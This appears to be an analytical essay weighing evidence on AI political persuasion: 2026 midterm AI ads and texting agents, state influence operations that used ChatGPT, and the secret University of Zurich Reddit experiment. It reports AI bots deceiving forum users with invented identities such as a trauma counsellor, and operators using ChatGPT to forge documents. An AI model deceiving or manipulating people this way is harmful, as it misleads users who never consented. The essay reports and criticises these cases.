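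Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reached a similar judgement with less confidence. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, because its visible effects seem too small for it to be more persuasive than that.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterm elections, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed four left-wing politicians hiding in a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". A Democratic strategist thought such ads failed partly because they were absurd.

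Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a huge effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. Polls can miss by several points for many reasons, and a candidate can gain votes from an advertisement and still lose. The advertisements also used AI mainly to make pictures cheaply. The chatbots that persuaded people in studies did so by answering their objections with facts, which a cartoon can't do.

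Campaigns' AI text messages are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign gives an AI agent its speeches, press releases and website, which the agent uses to answer any voter who replies to a first text. One vendor's system then scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the agent. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%).

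Tadepalli treats these numbers as a failure. He also says that 10% to 20% of the people who replied to that campaign stayed for an hour or more, but that figure comes from a partner at Vector, not from Parsi's campaign. In July, the same partner told KERA News (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026) that 10% to 20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts, which could take much less than an hour.

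Even a short exchange may be enough to persuade someone, since the median conversation in the American election experiment lasted about six minutes. The few people who reply may therefore be in much the same position as study participants. But the vendors' counts of conversations don't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

Texting at least engages more people than telephoning did. In 2024, a congressional candidate in Ohio tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. He said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds.

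### From a conversation to an election result

A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose 2% of voters have a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, their opinions move by 10 points on average, and half of that shift lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is 0.02 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.1 points. The table changes one figure at a time:

| Assumption | Low figure | Average shift (points) | High figure | Average shift (points) |
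|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have a conversation (2%) | 1% | 0.05 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Change in their opinions (10 points) | 4 points | 0.04 | 16 points | 0.16 |
| Share of the change that lasts (half) | One tenth | 0.02 | All of it | 0.2 |

The low figure for conversations is close to Vector's result, and the high one is for a scenario in which half the electorate talks to a chatbot that leans the same way. Four points is about what the Harris chatbot achieved with likely Trump voters, and 16 is the estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. How long the effect lasts is very uncertain. When chatbots reduced hostility between the parties, the effect had almost disappeared a month later, but Linch cites an experiment in which a reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months.

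If persuasion fades quickly, the effect nearly disappears. But even if opinions move by 16 points and none of the change fades, the average shift across all voters is only 0.32 points when only 2% of them take part. Better arguments can't make up for such low participation. A large effect requires many more people to have the conversation, which is Simon's point about attention.

A shift of 0.1 points could still decide a close election. Points on an attitude scale are not votes, so suppose instead that 120,000 of a state's 6 million voters talk to the chatbot, a tenth of them switch from one candidate to the other, and half of those switch back. The 6,000 who don't switch back move the margin by 12,000 votes, because each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

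At the prices Simon cites, persuading 6,000 voters would cost between $288,000 and $450,000, which a serious statewide campaign could afford. But those voters would have to be in the right state, and the campaign's opponent could buy the same service. In Parsi's case, 400 conversations would yield about 20 votes under the same assumptions.

### What governments have done with it

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is out of date. He relies on OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from 2024, which covered five operations that used its models. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's material spreads. Several operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

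Some later operations were just as obscure. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, whose "sovereignty" index favoured Russia. It seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that wrote comments blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills.

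In October, OpenAI reported a Russian operation that it rated 5, its highest rating to date. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials, and politicians in several countries commented publicly.

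An Iranian operation reported at the same time scored 4. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. But the operation's social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

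These cases show that AI-assisted propaganda can spread, but they are much weaker evidence that AI's arguments convince people. The Breakout Scale doesn't measure changes of opinion, and people wrote much of the Russian centre's research. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian operators used AI mainly to write internal reports. The operators may have exaggerated in some of those reports, because they also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI.

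The Iranian operators do seem to have found a way to get attention. They had to persuade a few editors, whose publications already had readers, instead of persuading readers one at a time. An average taken over the whole public would not show how much those editors mattered.

### The experiment on Change My View

The nearest thing to a field test of AI argument was a secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, bots run by University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 comments there, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Another bot searched people's profiles to help tailor the replies to them, and the researchers reviewed the comments before they were posted.

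The researchers counted "deltas", which a person who starts a discussion on the forum can award to comments that changed their view. Live Science reported that the researchers' draft put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Linch says the bots ranked around the 98th percentile of users.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". Nobody had consented to take part, and the rules banned both bots and undisclosed AI. The bots also used invented identities, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands.

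The researchers replied that they had ethical approval and that the benefits of understanding the threat outweighed the risks. The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It also said the findings would not be published. *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* from Asimov's Addendum (2025) pointed out that the lack of publication makes the claims hard to verify.

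Linch thinks the lying makes the test more realistic, because real propagandists will lie too. The bots also faced competition that laboratory chatbots don't, since anyone could answer or ignore them. But the experiment didn't test whether the bots could get people's attention, because people on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds and are already listening.

Deltas also show only what someone was willing to say in public that day, not what they believed a month later. A reader may have given one in response to a fictional trauma counsellor's experience rather than the argument. "Three to six times" can also sound larger than it is. If ordinary comments earned a delta 3% of the time, the bots' comments would have earned one 9% to 18% of the time, and most would still have changed nobody's view.

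### What observers could be missing

The bots spent four months on a closely moderated forum without any member flagging them, according to Dataconomy (2025). This weakens Tadepalli's observation that he sees many bots online and no sign that they persuade anyone, because people mostly notice the bots that are bad at passing for human. He doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting Nvidia sell chips to China changed a single mind, and he may be right about those accounts.

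Campaigns can also hide what works. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign claimed to have little use for data, and outsiders learned only afterwards that it had relied heavily on digital advertising. The most effective uses of AI in 2026 could likewise become known only years later.

Reports from AI companies are incomplete in a similar way. OpenAI can catch people who use ChatGPT, but the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik expects propagandists to prefer open models run on their own computers. The operations that OpenAI finds may therefore be the careless ones. None of this shows that successful hidden campaigns exist, and the claim that they do could never be disproved if missing evidence were treated as a sign of good concealment.

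A stronger reply to Simon is that people increasingly start the conversation themselves. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that ChatGPT had about 1 billion users by the midterms, five times as many as in 2024. *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, from Campaigns & Elections, cites a Pew survey in which 79% of Americans under 30 said they at least occasionally saw AI summaries when searching for information. About half found them somewhat trustworthy.

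These answers can favour one side even when nobody has told the AI to persuade. In the same article, researchers asked Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do about healthcare. It cited none of his own pages but did cite two organisations that had endorsed his opponent. Campaigns have noticed, and NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study advising them to write their websites with chatbots in mind.

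If half of all voters asked a chatbot about an election and half of any effect lasted, the chatbot would need to move them by only 0.4 points to match the texting campaign's 0.1-point average. But different companies' chatbots would have to lean the same way, or much of the effect would cancel out.

### What would count against each side

Researchers can't settle the dispute with election results if the effect is small. They would need roughly 4 million voters in each of two randomly chosen groups to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in how people vote.

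Testing the people who reply to a campaign's texts would be far easier. The campaign could randomly connect half of them to a chatbot that argues for the candidate and half to one that only explains how to vote, then have an independent firm poll both groups just before the election. If the arguments raised the candidate's support by 5 percentage points, about 1,600 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the effect. Vector had enough conversations for this even if only one person in ten answered the poll.

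A lasting difference of that size would count against Tadepalli's view because it would show that the laboratory effect persists among real voters. Simon could still answer that too few people reply. His argument would be harder to defend if reply rates rose from 1% or 2% to 20%, or if people randomly assigned to consult a chatbot about an election moved towards whatever it favoured.

The case for fearing AI persuasion would be much weaker if the difference between the two groups disappeared within weeks, if voters went on ignoring the texts as the models improved, and if people who consulted chatbots voted no differently from those who did not. Leaked records could also help either side, provided they included a campaign's own measurements of whether it had changed anyone's vote.
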